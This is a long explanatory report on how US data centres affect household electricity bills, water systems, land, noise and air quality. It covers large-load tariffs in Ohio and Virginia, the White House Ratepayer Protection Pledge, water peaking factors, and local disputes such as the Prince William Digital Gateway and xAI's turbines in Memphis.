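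Ohio has dealt with a smaller part of the problem. AEP Ohio holds auctions to buy power for customers who haven't chosen a supplier, including many households. A data centre that joined this default service at short notice could add a huge amount of demand. In August 2026, PUCO (2026) ordered the company to protect other customers from data centres' effect on energy prices. A data centre must now give 180 days' notice before joining, and AEP Ohio buys its power separately and charges it the full cost. However, households and data centres still depend on the same PJM market, so demand from data centres can raise household prices.

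### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

On 4 March 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed a pledge at the White House to protect households from higher electricity costs. The White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) calls on companies to pay the full cost of their energy and infrastructure, "no matter what". Signatories promise to build, bring or buy new power supplies and to pay for all the grid upgrades their sites need. They also agree to negotiate separate rates with utilities and states, and to pay those rates whether or not they use the power. The last two commitments concern local jobs and making backup generators available during shortages "whenever possible".

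Many utilities and developers joined the pledge in July, as did 23 governors, all Republicans. Boak and Daly (2026), in *Trump expands a voluntary pledge to protect consumers from high utility bills*, reported that at least 187 companies had joined in total, including 55 utilities and 27 data-centre developers. By November the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* web page listed more than 300 organisations. Many are rural electric cooperatives, which supply power to data centres but don't build them.

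The White House says the signatories deliver about 80% of the power used by American homes and businesses, and that the pledge protects 263 million people. These figures show how many people the signatories serve, but nobody has measured the pledge's effect on their bills.

The pledge has no enforcement mechanism. The White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* (2026) calls the commitments national policy, but it sets no penalties and assigns no agency to check compliance. The Regulatory Assistance Project's *Ratepayer protection reality part 1* also notes that the pledge does not directly change state or federal policy. The governors and utilities made a weaker promise than the technology companies. They agreed to apply the principles "to the greatest extent possible in our respective positions". The governor of Virginia, the state with the most data centres, did not sign.

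States have most of the power to make the pledge binding because they regulate retail electricity prices. Klaus and MacCarthy (2026), in *The pledge to protect ratepayers from AI data center costs needs enforcement*, urge legislatures and regulators to do so. They wrote for the Brookings Institution, a think tank that receives donations from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. They report that Texas requires large customers to pay connection costs in advance but rejected a requirement for separate tariffs. Georgia's legislature considered but did not pass a ban on charging other customers for data centres' electricity costs.

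Pennsylvania's governor has proposed that data centre developers lose a sales-tax exemption unless they pay the full cost of new generation built for them and meet other conditions. The state expects the exemption to cost more than $517 million a year by 2030–31. In Congress, members of both parties have introduced bills based on similar principles.

### What individual companies have agreed to pay

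Companies have also made their own commitments, which differ in the costs they cover. In January 2026, Microsoft announced a plan to ask utilities and regulators to set its rates high enough to cover the costs of serving its data centres, which are the same costs a large-load tariff addresses.

Anthropic, which is not on the White House list, went further in February. It promised to pay for all the grid upgrades needed to connect its data centres and to bring new generation online to match their demand. It also said that, until that generation is running, it would work with utilities and outside experts to estimate and cover the effect of its demand on consumers' prices. This last promise is unusual because it covers a rise in the prices that consumers share. But its value depends on the estimate, and studies disagree widely on how much data centres raise prices.

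Contracts with utilities are more specific than public promises. The White House's *President Trump’s Ratepayer Protection Pledge Secures American AI Dominance, Protects Consumers* (2026) describes several:

| Company | Utility or location | What the company covers |
|---|---|---|
| Google and Oracle | DTE Energy, Michigan | Full energy and capacity costs |
| Amazon | Entergy, Mississippi | New transmission and related costs |
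| Meta | Entergy, Louisiana | All the costs of connecting its site |
| QTS and other developers | Alliant Energy, Wisconsin | All energy and infrastructure costs of their sites |
| Crusoe | Abilene, Texas | Its own gas-fired generation and batteries for a 900 MW campus |

These descriptions are too short to show who would pay for a power plant or regional line if the customer left. Paying to connect a site, as Meta does in Louisiana, commits a company to less than paying for all the energy and capacity the site needs.

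The White House also says that agreements in Indiana will return at least $1.4 billion to customers over 15 years. It expects a typical household in Georgia to save more than $100 a year, or about $8 a month. That would be more than most estimates of how much data centres had raised bills by 2024. But these figures are mostly projections, and they depend on what the utility assumes bills would have been without the data centres.

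### Bringing new power plants

Adding supply limits increases in shared prices more directly than a tariff does. In the Texas model, letting companies build gas-fired plants near the data centres cuts the increase in household costs by 44%, but households still pay more.

The benefit depends on whether the plant adds to the supply. If a data centre buys the output of an existing plant, other customers have to replace that power. The pledge therefore refers to "new or otherwise additive power plants", but it does not specify the type of plant or whether it must be on site, according to McDermott's *7 tech giants pledge to self-supply power for data centers*. A company might sign a virtual power purchase agreement, a financial contract with a plant that can be in another region. A plant in another region may do little to lower prices near the data centre.

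A data centre that opens two years before its power plant relies on existing supply in the meantime. President Trump said in July that companies would have electricity left over for the grid and that household bills would fall. Boak and Daly reported that it was unclear whether data centres would generate enough electricity themselves to offset rising demand.

If a data centre with its own power plant also wants the grid as a backup, the utility still has to keep capacity ready for it. AEP Ohio lets a customer subtract its own generation from its contracted power only if the customer installs equipment that instantly cuts its demand when that generation fails. A data centre that needs 100 MW and has a 60 MW plant could then contract for 40 MW, but it would have to cut its demand by 60 MW at once if the plant stopped.

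These plants also create local air pollution, which the grid savings don't offset for people living nearby.

### Cutting use at peak hours

Utilities and grid operators plan for the few hours a year when demand is highest. A data centre that reliably cuts its use in those hours needs less new generating capacity. If PJM could leave that demand out of its peak forecast, the capacity price could fall for everyone.

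Data centres would need to cut their power use only occasionally. *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), by Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University, studied 22 large US grid areas that together cover about 95% of national peak demand. It estimated that these areas could supply 76 GW of new demand without new generating capacity if the new customers cut their annual use by 0.25%. This equals about 22 hours a year at full power, but most cuts would be partial and spread over about 85 hours. With cuts of 1%, the areas could supply 126 GW.

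The study compared new demand with past peaks and did not model transmission limits. A data centre behind an overloaded line might have to cut its electricity use more often, or might still need a new line. The estimate is therefore more reliable for savings on power plants than for savings on transmission lines.

A data centre operator can pause training an AI model and continue later, but people using a finished model expect an immediate answer. Batteries or backup generators can keep the computers running while the site takes less power from the grid, though permits may limit how long diesel generators can run.

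Ohio's tariff bars new data centres from an AEP Ohio pilot scheme that bases a customer's transmission charge on its use in the single hour of highest demand in the previous year. At $14.64 per kilowatt, a site in the scheme that cut its use from 50 MW to 10 MW in that hour would lower its monthly charge from $732,000 to about $146,000. Excluding new data centres stops them from shifting most of their share of existing transmission costs to other customers by cutting back for an hour, but it also removes a strong incentive to reduce demand at the peak.

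### Disputes over contracts, discounts and cost shares

Consumer advocates object that the public often cannot check whether a data centre pays its full costs. In one case, an Amazon subsidiary asked Ohio's regulator for a discount on the transmission charges for its campuses. The size of the discount and the amount of power a campus had to use to qualify were blacked out in the public version of the application. The utility, AEP Ohio, periodically adjusts its transmission charge to match its actual costs, so a discount for one customer leaves more for the others to pay.

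Companies reply that contracts contain commercially sensitive information, and that a discount can still benefit other customers if it attracts a data centre that pays more than the costs it adds. The point about discounts is true in principle, but outsiders need to know the price and the added costs to check whether it holds for a particular contract. A regulator could keep a company's technical plans secret and still publish those two figures.

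In Virginia, the main dispute is over costs that the new tariff does not assign. The Piedmont Environmental Council, a conservation group, says the regulator should have required data centres to pay for transmission lines that directly serve their campuses. Clean Virginia's *State Corporation Commission Approves Dominion Rate Hike, Punts on Data Center Costs* (2025) criticises the regulator for leaving the division of generation costs to a 2027 case. The Southern Environmental Law Center's *Dominion customers to see rate increase* (2025), however, welcomes the much stronger financial requirements for large customers.

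Minimum payments guarantee that a data centre keeps paying its share of these costs, but that share may be too low. If data centres account for 20% of peak demand but caused nearly all of a new investment, dividing its cost in proportion to peak demand still charges other customers for 80% of it.

Industry groups argue that some tariffs are too strict. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and the Ohio Manufacturers' Association appealed against AEP Ohio's tariff, but the regulator rejected their appeal, News 5 Cleveland reported. The association then took the case to the state's Supreme Court and called the tariff unlawful and discriminatory in its *Energy Weekly Briefing* (2025). The complaint has some merit, because a factory that needs 100 MW can also leave the utility with unused lines but does not face the same terms. Virginia's rule avoids this problem by applying to all very large customers.

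*Undermining Ohio's Competitive Edge* (2026), from the Buckeye Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that the tariff could drive data centres to other states. Ohio would then lose investment, tax revenue and customers that could share the cost of the grid. Households in Ohio might still face higher prices, since a data centre that moved to another part of PJM would raise demand in the same capacity market.

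### Whether the tariffs have protected households

No published study has yet compared household bills before and after a large-load tariff. Ohio's tariff took effect only in July 2025, and Virginia's has not started. Watten and colleagues used data that end in 2024, so their finding that data centres lowered prices does not reflect the effect of these tariffs.

The best early evidence from Ohio concerns demand. AEP Ohio reported that developers' requests fell from 30,000 MW to about 5,700 MW once the tariff required financial commitments, according to WOWO's *Data Center Energy Demand Dispute Heads to Ohio Supreme Court*. For comparison, peak demand from all the company's customers has been between 8,000 and 10,500 MW in recent years. According to Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026), the company says the tariff filtered out speculative projects. Critics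 say the 30,000 MW figure was exaggerated.

Both could be right, and some serious developers may also have gone elsewhere because of the terms. Either way, AEP Ohio no longer has to plan for 24,300 MW of demand that nobody will guarantee to pay for. Better forecasts could also lower the capacity price across PJM, where expected demand from data centres has raised auction costs. This may be the tariff's largest benefit to households, but only if AEP Ohio had included those projects in the forecasts it sent to PJM.

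The effect on bills will be hard to measure because other costs are rising at the same time. The Virginia State Corporation Commission's *Final Order* (2025), which created the state's new tariff, also ruled on Dominion's request for an extra $822 million in revenue for 2026 and a further $345 million for 2027. The commission approved less than Dominion requested, but household rates still rose. A fair test would compare similar utilities with and without such a tariff over several years, and separate the cost of wires from wholesale prices, which the tariff cannot control.

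## How much water do data centres use, and can local systems supply it?

US data centres use a small share of the public water supply each year, but many use most of their water on the few hottest days. Water utilities have to size their treatment plants, pumps and pipes for those days. A data centre with modest annual use can therefore take up all of a small town's spare capacity.

### How much water data centres use

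Han and colleagues estimate that US data centres withdrew 68 to 79 million gallons a day for cooling in 2024 (a US gallon is 3.8 litres). Public water systems in the 48 contiguous states withdraw about 35,400 million gallons a day, so data centres took roughly 0.2% of that amount.

Water use varies enormously from site to site. *How Much Water Do Data Centers Use?* (Cooley and Shimabuku, 2026), a brief for the water research group Pacific Institute, collects reported withdrawals for 65 large facilities around the world. They ranged from 270 gallons a day to 3.9 million. The median was 121,000 gallons a day, but the average was 436,000 because a few sites used far more than the rest. About 76% of the water was of drinking quality. The figures come mainly from Google and Microsoft and leave out the size of each site, so they can't be used to calculate how much water a megawatt of computing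 needs.

Water usage effectiveness (WUE) measures the litres of water a site consumes per kilowatt-hour (kWh) used by its computing equipment. The most widely quoted US average, 0.36 litres per kWh, is Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's (LBNL) modelled estimate for 2023. LBNL's 2026 update covers electricity, and Smith and colleagues leave water to future research.

For 2024, Han and colleagues calculated a higher average of about 0.53 litres from the sustainability reports of 12 companies, whose individual figures ranged from 0.06 to 1.36 litres. The five hyperscale operators among them run about 86% of US hyperscale computing load, but the seven colocation companies run only 22% of colocation load. Several companies publish only worldwide totals, so the researchers had to assume what share of their water and electricity use was in the United States. The average is more reliable than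 a purely modelled one, but still uncertain for colocation sites.

### What a 100 MW computing load would need

A computing load of 100 MW running all day uses 2.4 million kWh. At 0.36 litres per kWh, the site consumes 864,000 litres a day, or about 0.23 million gallons. If 75% of the water it withdraws evaporates, it must withdraw about 0.3 million gallons on an average day.

The peaking factor is a facility's highest daily water use divided by its average daily use. At a peaking factor of 6, this site would withdraw 1.8 million gallons on its peak day. The newer average WUE raises every figure by almost half:

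| WUE (litres per kWh) | Consumed, average day | Withdrawn, average day | Withdrawn, peak day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 0.23 million gallons | 0.30 million | 1.8 million |
| 0.53 | 0.34 million gallons | 0.45 million | 2.7 million |

According to Han and colleagues, a 100 MW load with evaporative cooling generally needs 0.5 to 2.5 million gallons on the peak day, and possibly more than 5 million in a hot climate. The table's figure of 2.7 million is slightly above the usual range because it combines an average WUE with a high peaking factor, and few sites have both. Sites that evaporate water all year tend to have a high WUE and a low peaking factor, while those that use water only in hot weather tend to have the reverse.

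Many utilities could not supply even 1.8 million gallons from their spare capacity. In the Environmental Protection Agency's most recent national survey, from 2006, systems serving 10,001 to 50,000 people could treat an average of 0.84 million gallons a day more than their customers' peak demand. For systems serving 100,001 to 500,000 people, the average was 3.86 million. Han and colleagues expect spare capacity today to be similar or smaller, because utilities usually expand only as their population grows.

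### Why the peaking factor can exceed 10

Homes, offices and factories use water throughout the year, and their combined peaking factor (the ratio of peak to average use) is usually 1.5 to 2.5. Data centres with conventional cooling towers also use water all year, but many newer sites cool with outside air and add evaporation only in hot weather, perhaps 5% to 15% of the time. This lowers their annual use much more than their peak use, so their peaking factor rises.

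Han and colleagues found factors that often reach 6 and sometimes exceed 10:

| Location | How the site or sites use water | Peaking factor | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix, Arizona | Cooling towers all year | at least 2.2 | Monthly data, adjusted to a daily peak |
| West Des Moines area, Iowa | Evaporation in hot weather | at least 6.5 | Monthly data, adjusted to a daily peak |
| Lebanon, Indiana | Evaporation in hot weather | at least 6.3 | Planned allocation |
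| Prince William County area, Virginia | Many sites with different designs | 10 | Measured in 2024 |
| Wisconsin AI campus | Up to 480 hours a year | over 30 | Requested capacity and expected average use |

These figures are not equally reliable. The researchers estimated the highest day's water use in Phoenix and Iowa by multiplying the monthly peaks by 1.5, the minimum adjustment in regulatory guidance. Planned figures include a safety margin, so the actual peak may be lower. But a utility still has to reserve the capacity it has promised and cannot offer it to anyone else.

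Storage tanks can cover a few hours of high demand but not a heatwave lasting weeks. In 2022 West Des Moines Water Works said it would consider further data centres only if they could significantly reduce their peak use. The data centre it already served was its largest customer by annual volume in 2024 and 2025, though it used relatively little water in cooler months.

### The forecast for 2030

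Han and colleagues estimate future needs by extending the growth rates in LBNL's 2024 forecast of computing load to 2030. They multiply the load by water usage effectiveness (WUE) to find consumption, then divide by the share of withdrawn water that evaporates to find withdrawals. To estimate peak demand, they multiply average daily withdrawals by a peaking factor of 4.5, which they consider conservative.

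If WUE stays at its 2024 level, data centres would withdraw 80 to 150 billion gallons in 2030. This would be 0.6% to 1.1% of all withdrawals by US public water systems, but 4% to 7% of their consumption. The share of consumption is higher because other customers return most of their water through the sewers.

| Annual change in WUE | New peak capacity, 2024–2030 | Cost with low growth | Cost with high growth |
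|---|---|---|---|
| None | 697–1,451 million gallons a day | $7–28bn | $15–58bn |
| 5% fall | 431–972 million | $4–17bn | $10–39bn |
| 10% fall | 227–604 million | $2–9bn | $6–24bn |

New York City supplies about 1 billion gallons of water a day to nearly 9 million people, whereas data centres would use their full water capacity on only a few days a year.

The cost estimates are based on a range of $10 million to $40 million for each million gallons a day of capacity, which the researchers drew from 17 projects. Some of the capacity already exists, so the estimates reflect its value rather than what utilities will have to spend.

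More recent electricity forecasts point towards the lower half of the range. Smith and colleagues project 649 TWh for 2030, which implies about 477 TWh for computing at a PUE of 1.36. Han and colleagues assume 411 TWh in their low case and 731 TWh in their high case. The capacity needed also depends on how many developers choose evaporative cooling, and water shortages may push them towards other designs.

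### Three places with a large request

In 2025 a developer asked Newton County, Georgia, for about 6 million gallons of water a day, which could have used up the county's entire surplus. "We just don't have the water," a county water authority representative said. According to Han and colleagues, local water rates were likely to rise by 33% over two years to pay for new capacity unless the county found outside funding, whereas they typically rise by about 2% a year. Data centres would not be responsible for the whole increase, because the new capacity would also serve other growth.

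A project for an economic development district in Lebanon, Indiana, will add 25 million gallons a day of water supply and 15 million of wastewater treatment over about six years. The new supply will cost $560 million, upgrades to existing infrastructure $225 million and wastewater treatment $350 million. Meta's data centre there has an allocation of 8 million gallons a day, or 32% of the new supply, and may be unable to run at full capacity until that water arrives in 2031. Its planned peak daily use is at least 6.3 times its average, which implies that it would use no more than about 1.3 million gallons on an average day.

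In Botetourt County, Virginia, the water source itself limits supply. A planned Google site would initially receive 2 million gallons a day and could later receive 8 million, about 30 times what the area's biggest current user, a drinks bottler, takes. According to county records, the expansion "will limit the water supply available" to other places, and the water authority will need new sources. Finding a source and bringing it into service can take 20 years or more, much longer than building a data centre.

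### When water is scarce and when pipes are too small

Akinade, Amanambu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop*, compare the water a data centre evaporates on its peak day with the most its utility can deliver in a day. Across ten US sites, evaporation ranges from 0.2% to 134% of the utility's capacity. At 134%, the utility could not cover evaporation alone, even if it had no other customers.

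A site with a much lower score can still need more water than the utility can supply. The index counts only the water that evaporates, so if 75% of the water withdrawn evaporates, a site scoring 75% would need the utility's entire capacity. The index also compares the site with total capacity, most of which other customers already use, so a site scoring 20% could easily need more than the utility has to spare.

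Water supply depends on local rivers as well as pipes. Akinade and colleagues report that withdrawing 3.7 million gallons a day would take 0.05% of the usable flow in the Missouri River during a drought, but 104% in Arizona's Salt River. A city near a large river may still need more capacity. The Dalles, Oregon, is beside the Columbia River, but it wants to expand a reservoir on federal land to support growth that includes a Google data centre. The expansion needs federal approval.

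Many data centres are in places where water is scarce for at least part of the year. *Balancing Bits and Drops* (Talukder, Bin Rahim and colleagues, 2026) covers 4,147 US locations and finds that nearly 75% face water stress in at least one month a year. About 30% face extreme stress in at least one month, and 12% face stress all year.

The researchers modelled how much water is left in each county each month after the needs of people and ecosystems are met. A county is stressed if it has less left than a national reference level, and extremely stressed if it has no more than a hundredth of that level. A county can therefore be classed as stressed fairly easily. The study also counts a small server building and a giant campus equally, and a site in a stressed county may use hardly any water. The 75% is the share of locations that need care over water, and it doesn't measure how many are causing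 a shortage.

### Saving water can use more electricity

Dry cooling saves water but needs more electricity, especially on hot days. Han and colleagues report that evaporative cooling can cut a site's peak power demand by 10% to 35% compared with dry cooling. If a site with a 100 MW computing load draws 115 MW at the summer peak with evaporative cooling, it would draw about 128 to 177 MW with dry cooling. The grid would have to supply the extra 13 to 62 MW.

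The higher estimates come from technology companies, which have an interest in presenting their water use as a service to the grid. Over a whole year, the difference is smaller. One company's Nevada data centre, which uses mainly dry cooling, had an annual PUE 6.4% to 10.2% higher than a site the company cools mainly by evaporation.

Some dry-cooled sites might have used water if it had been available. Many data centres in Loudoun County, Virginia, use dry cooling, partly because their servers can tolerate warmer air. Han and colleagues calculate that if all of them had chosen evaporative cooling, demand on the hottest days could have exceeded what the large local utility had available. A town that welcomes a "zero-water" design may therefore be reducing demand for water by increasing demand on the electricity grid.

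They propose that water and power utilities plan together. A site with both evaporative and dry cooling could evaporate water when electricity is short, and switch to dry cooling when water is short and solar power is plentiful. This would help less in a long heatwave, when water and power supplies can both be under strain.

### Water used to generate the electricity

Dry cooling also moves some water use to power plants. Gas, coal and nuclear plants evaporate water to cool their steam, and water evaporates from the reservoirs behind hydroelectric dams. LBNL estimated that US data centres consumed 17 billion gallons of water on site in 2023, and that generating their electricity consumed 12 times as much, according to Latitude Media's *Data centers' hidden water footprint is linked to the grid*.

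*The Data Center Water Problem Is Soluble*, a paper by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, attributes much of that multiple to hydropower. According to the paper, plants that produce electricity from steam consume about 0.47 gallons of water per kWh. If all data-centre electricity came from such plants, generating it would consume roughly five times as much water as data centres use on site. Published estimates range from 2.4 to 12 times, according to Cooley and Shimabuku.

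Power plants would consume about 1.3 million gallons of water a day to supply the 115 MW site, at 0.47 gallons per kWh, compared with 0.23 million gallons on site. The regional average ranges from 0.13 gallons per kWh in California, which has a lot of solar power, to 2.1 in the Pacific Northwest, where a lot of water evaporates from reservoirs.

Forecasts of this indirect use are even harder to compare. Ceres, a non-profit group that works with investors, expects it to increase by 4.1 to 7.6 trillion gallons by 2030, according to ESG Dive, a trade news site. That increase is about 20 to 36 times LBNL's estimate of total indirect consumption in 2023, so Ceres is probably counting withdrawals, most of which power plants return to rivers and lakes. Bluefield Research, a water-market research firm, expects power generation to account for 72% of data centres' total water consumption by the end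 of the decade, or about 2.6 times their on-site use.

Power plants mostly use untreated water, often far from the data centre, so they do not use the capacity of the town's treatment plant. They can still add to water shortages elsewhere. Talukder and colleagues found that the power plants supplying data centres in Dallas, Las Vegas and Columbus are in substantially more water-stressed areas than the data centres are.

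The same researchers found that dry cooling generally reduces water use, even counting the water used by power plants, if the site's PUE rises from 1.2 to no more than about 1.5. At 1.8 or above, the savings shrink and carbon emissions rise considerably. Even at 1.5, dry cooling can worsen water scarcity if the extra electricity comes from very dry areas. It is most useful where water is scarcer near the data centre than near the power plants.

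### The case that the problem is overstated

The national figures support those who think the concern is exaggerated. Public supply makes up about 14.5% of US water withdrawals, so even if data centres used 1.1% of it in 2030, that would be less than 0.2% of the national total. Crop irrigation accounts for 43%. ITIF estimates that data centres and the power plants supplying them account for less than 1% of US water consumption, and finds persistent regional shortages only in the arid Southwest and the central High Plains. It also considers water a convenient argument for people who oppose data centres for other reasons.

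Newer cooling systems also need less water. Nvidia designed its Rubin generation of AI equipment to accept coolant as warm as 113°F (45°C), so outdoor air can cool it even in warm climates. Microsoft has introduced AI data centres that recirculate their coolant and consume no water for cooling. ITIF therefore argues that states can solve the problem through better reporting and standards, without national limits or bans.

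This is a strong answer to fears that data centres will exhaust the country's water, but a weaker one for a town with a small treatment plant. Newton and Botetourt counties are in the East, where ITIF considers water plentiful overall. Low-water designs can help such places, but existing sites will keep their equipment for years. According to Han and colleagues, even liquid-cooled AI racks release about 20% or more of their heat into the air. Meta's campus in Lebanon recirculates its coolant but still has an allocation of 8 million gallons a day for the hottest weather.

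Comparisons with farms and golf courses have a similar weakness, because most farms do not use treated drinking water and at most about 10% of the water used on golf courses is drinkable. The comparisons are fair where both users draw on the same river or aquifer, since water that a farm saves there could supply a data centre. ITIF names golf courses as a less efficient use of water but gives no figures. Comparisons with hamburgers are even less useful, because most of a hamburger's water footprint is rain that fell on the cattle's feed crops, and possibly less than 2% comes from public water systems.

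Industry representatives also cite a 2024 study by Virginia's legislative auditors to argue that most data centres use no more water than a large office building. In Cooley and Shimabuku's sample of 65 facilities, however, 91% withdrew more than the average large US office building, and the median facility used 6.7 times as much. Both findings can be true, because the sample consists mostly of big technology companies' sites around the world, while the auditors studied Virginia. The office average, 18,000 gallons a day, is from 2012.

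Comparing a data centre's average water use with an office building's can be accurate but leave out peak-day demand, which matters most to a utility. One Wisconsin campus expects to use about 23,000 gallons on an average day, only slightly more than a large office building, but has asked for 700,000 gallons on its peak day, more than 30 times as much.

### Reclaimed water and company-funded works

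Some data centres use reclaimed water for cooling, which is treated wastewater that is not clean enough to drink. This leaves more drinking water for other customers, but the utility may need separate pipes and extra treatment. If the wastewater would otherwise have flowed into a river, evaporating it leaves less water for people and wildlife downstream.

Rainwater can help cool smaller data centres. Talukder and colleagues modelled a 10 MW site with a million-gallon tank and a million square feet of roofs and paving to collect rain. The rainwater could supply most of the site's cooling water in many of the main US markets, but much less in Phoenix and Denver, where water is most valuable. A 100 MW site would need about ten times the collection area, or 230 acres, to supply the same share.

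Operators can also move some computing to places and times where water is more plentiful. The same study found that this could cut water use, weighted by local scarcity, by up to 25%. That is an upper limit, because the calculation assumed perfect knowledge of future conditions.

Where a town still needs more capacity, the developer can usually afford it. At $10 million to $40 million per million gallons of daily capacity, the 1.8 million gallons a day in the worked example would cost $18 million to $73 million. This is less than 2% of the $4 billion to $5 billion that the IEA's figures imply for a cutting-edge 100 MW AI data centre. Split among the residents of a town of 10,000, it would be $1,800 to $7,300 per person.

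Several companies have agreed to pay for such works, as Han and colleagues describe:

| Location | Peak water capacity | Cost of works |
|---|---|---|
| Leesburg, Virginia | 0.64 million gallons a day | $25 million, from Microsoft |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.2 million | over $100 million, from the developer |
| Botetourt County, Virginia | up to 8 million | about $300 million, which the water authority expects Google to pay |
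| Amazon's campuses in Louisiana | not stated | up to $400 million, from Amazon |

The Wisconsin project cost more than twice as much per gallon as the top of the researchers' range, so a town should not rely on averages when it negotiates. News reports first described the 1.2 million gallons as cooling water, but the developer later said the water was for fighting fires.

Many technology companies have also promised to become "water positive" by restoring more water to the environment than they consume. Restoration projects can help a river over a year, but they do not increase the capacity of the treatment plant that has to supply the data centre when demand peaks in summer. Han and colleagues instead propose a "pipe neutral" commitment, under which a company adds as much peak capacity to the local water system as it uses.

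Even if a data centre pays for construction, the utility must maintain the new plant for decades. If the utility charges only by the gallon, a site that uses little water for most of the year will contribute little to that maintenance. A charge for reserved capacity would solve this, as minimum payments do for electricity.

### What operators have to disclose

Most operators publish only annual water use, often as one total for the whole company. A town cannot work out from such a figure how much water a proposed site will need on its peak day. Companies often treat the water capacity they have reserved as a business secret.

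Legislatures in Virginia, New Jersey and California passed bills requiring data centres to report their water use, but governors vetoed all three, according to ITIF. In 2025, Minnesota passed a law that requires its Department of Natural Resources to evaluate large data-centre projects before they apply for water permits.

ITIF wants states to require every site above a threshold such as 1 MW to report its water sources, withdrawals, consumption and peak daily use. Developers would also have to state the finished site's expected demand when they apply for permits. These rules would override confidentiality agreements. Han and colleagues also recommend publishing each site's peak withdrawal, consumption and discharge. As with electricity contracts, a utility could publish how much water it has promised without revealing a company's technical plans.

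## What do data centres do to land, air, noise and local finances?

Large data centres can bring a county a lot of tax revenue but few permanent jobs. The nearest residents put up with most of the noise and lose nearby open land. Sites that burn gas for their own power can also pollute the air for miles.

### Land and power lines

Georgia Tech's *Data Centers Are Booming. Who Benefits?* describes data centres that cover more than 1,000 acres. The proposed Prince William Digital Gateway in northern Virginia would have covered about 2,100 acres, two and a half times the area of New York's Central Park. According to All Virginia News' *Failed Digital Gateway data center project changed Northern Virginia’s future* (2026), opponents counted up to 37 planned buildings, some of them 50 to 100 feet tall, and 14 substations. The Piedmont Environmental Council, which fought the project, estimated that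 it would need 3 to 6 GW of power.

Data centres take an estimated 350 to 700 acres per gigawatt, so 100 GW would need at most 70,000 acres, less than 0.01% of the roughly 880 million acres of US farmland. They therefore pose little threat to the national food supply, but one campus can replace several neighbouring farms, and the land is unlikely to return to farming.

The power lines that serve data centres also take up land. The Digital Gateway would have required several 500-kilovolt transmission lines. The corridor for such a line is typically 150 to 200 feet wide, so each mile takes 18 to 24 acres. Farmers can usually keep growing crops under the wires, but nobody can build there. A line may also cross counties that get none of the data centre's tax revenue.

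New data centres are increasingly built in rural areas. *Is the data center boom affecting residential real estate?* (Marek) describes a study of data centres of at least 50 MW by the property website Realtor.com. The typical site that opened in 2026 had 32 homes per square mile around it, compared with 116 for one that opened in 2017. Fewer people live close enough to hear the newer sites, but more of the land they use is likely to be countryside.

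### The Prince William Digital Gateway

Some residents wanted the Digital Gateway. Landowners near Gainesville who hoped to sell to developers approached members of the county board in late 2020. Ann Wheeler, then the board's chair, saw data centres as a way for the county to rely less on taxing homes. The board changed the county's long-term land-use plan in November 2022 and rezoned the land in December 2023, after a 27-hour hearing.

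The site lay beside Manassas National Battlefield Park. Local homeowners and the American Battlefield Trust, a preservation group, sued the county in January 2024. In August 2025 a judge voided the rezonings because the county had not given proper public notice, and Virginia's Court of Appeals upheld that decision on 31 March 2026.

By then the board had a new chair, who was critical of data centres. In April it voted unanimously to stop defending the rezonings, after the county had spent $1.72 million on legal costs, The Washington Times (2026) reported. Compass, one of the two developers, also dropped out. The other, QTS, ended the project on 2 July. QTS said the campus would have brought tens of billions of dollars of investment and thousands of long-term jobs (InsideNoVa, *Digital Gateway data center project dies after final developer withdraws appeal*).

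The courts ruled only on public notice, not on whether the campus would harm the battlefield or its neighbours. A board that still wanted the project could have corrected the notice and voted again. Betsy Merritt of the National Trust for Historic Preservation therefore credits public opposition with stopping the project, because voters had removed its supporters from office. WTOP's *Prince William Co. supervisors deny 2,000-acre Dulles South data center plans* (2026) supports her view, reporting that the board unanimously rejected another campus of nearly 2,000 acres five days after QTS withdrew. The 2022 change to the land-use plan remains in place, so the dispute over the original site could return.

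### Why a hum can meet the limit and still disturb

Most data centre noise comes from fans, which push air through the servers and over the cooling equipment outside. Compressors add a deeper tone. The fans and compressors run day and night. Diesel generators are louder but run mainly during tests and power cuts. Turbines at sites that generate their own electricity can also run constantly.

Local rules usually set a maximum sound level in decibels at the property line or the nearest home, often with a lower limit at night. An increase of 10 decibels means ten times the sound power, which people hear as roughly twice as loud. A hundred identical fans are 20 decibels louder than one. A campus can therefore grow much noisier as it adds equipment, even if every machine meets its noise specification.

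Most noise limits use A-weighted decibels (dBA), which give less weight to low-pitched sound because the human ear is less sensitive to it. A-weighting lowers the reading for a deep hum at 63 hertz by 26 decibels. C-weighting (dBC) hardly lowers the reading for low-pitched sound.

| Sound outside a house | Actual level | A-weighted | C-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone at 1,000 hertz | 49 decibels | 49 dBA | 49 dBC |
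| Hum at 63 hertz | 75 decibels | 49 dBA | 74 dBC |

A low hum and a higher-pitched tone can both comply with a night limit of 50 dBA. But walls and windows block the higher tone much better, so the hum would be more noticeable in a bedroom. A steady hum can also be harder to ignore than passing traffic with the same average level. A second limit in dBC, which gives more weight to low frequencies than dBA does, would restrict the hum.

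Much of the evidence on disturbance comes from residents' accounts. In Southaven, Mississippi, people living near gas turbines that power an AI data centre have filed a class action over the noise. They say they have lost sleep and that the noise has lowered their home values, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026).

### Diesel generators

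Diesel engines emit fine particles and nitrogen oxides, gases that irritate the lungs and help form ozone and more fine particles. *Air Quality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions Assessment of Data Centers in Texas* (2025) estimates that a backup generator tested monthly runs for 50 to 150 hours a year. Ten 2.5 MW generators, each tested for 100 hours a year, would emit about 12 tonnes of nitrogen oxides annually. By the same calculation, a 100 MW site with 40 such generators would emit about 48 tonnes.

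A hundred hours a year is more than eight hours of testing a month, so sites with shorter tests would emit much less. But in a long power cut, all the generators in an area might run at once.

### The xAI turbines in Memphis and Southaven

Gas turbines emit less nitrogen oxide per unit of electricity than diesel generators, but a data centre may run the turbines all day for months. xAI has done this at both of its large data centres in Memphis, Tennessee.

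xAI installed turbines at Colossus 1 in 2024 without air permits. Aerial photographs from April 2025 showed 35 turbines, although the company had applied to run 15, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*. After the law center, which represents opponents in court, threatened to sue, xAI removed the unpermitted turbines and the county approved the other 15.

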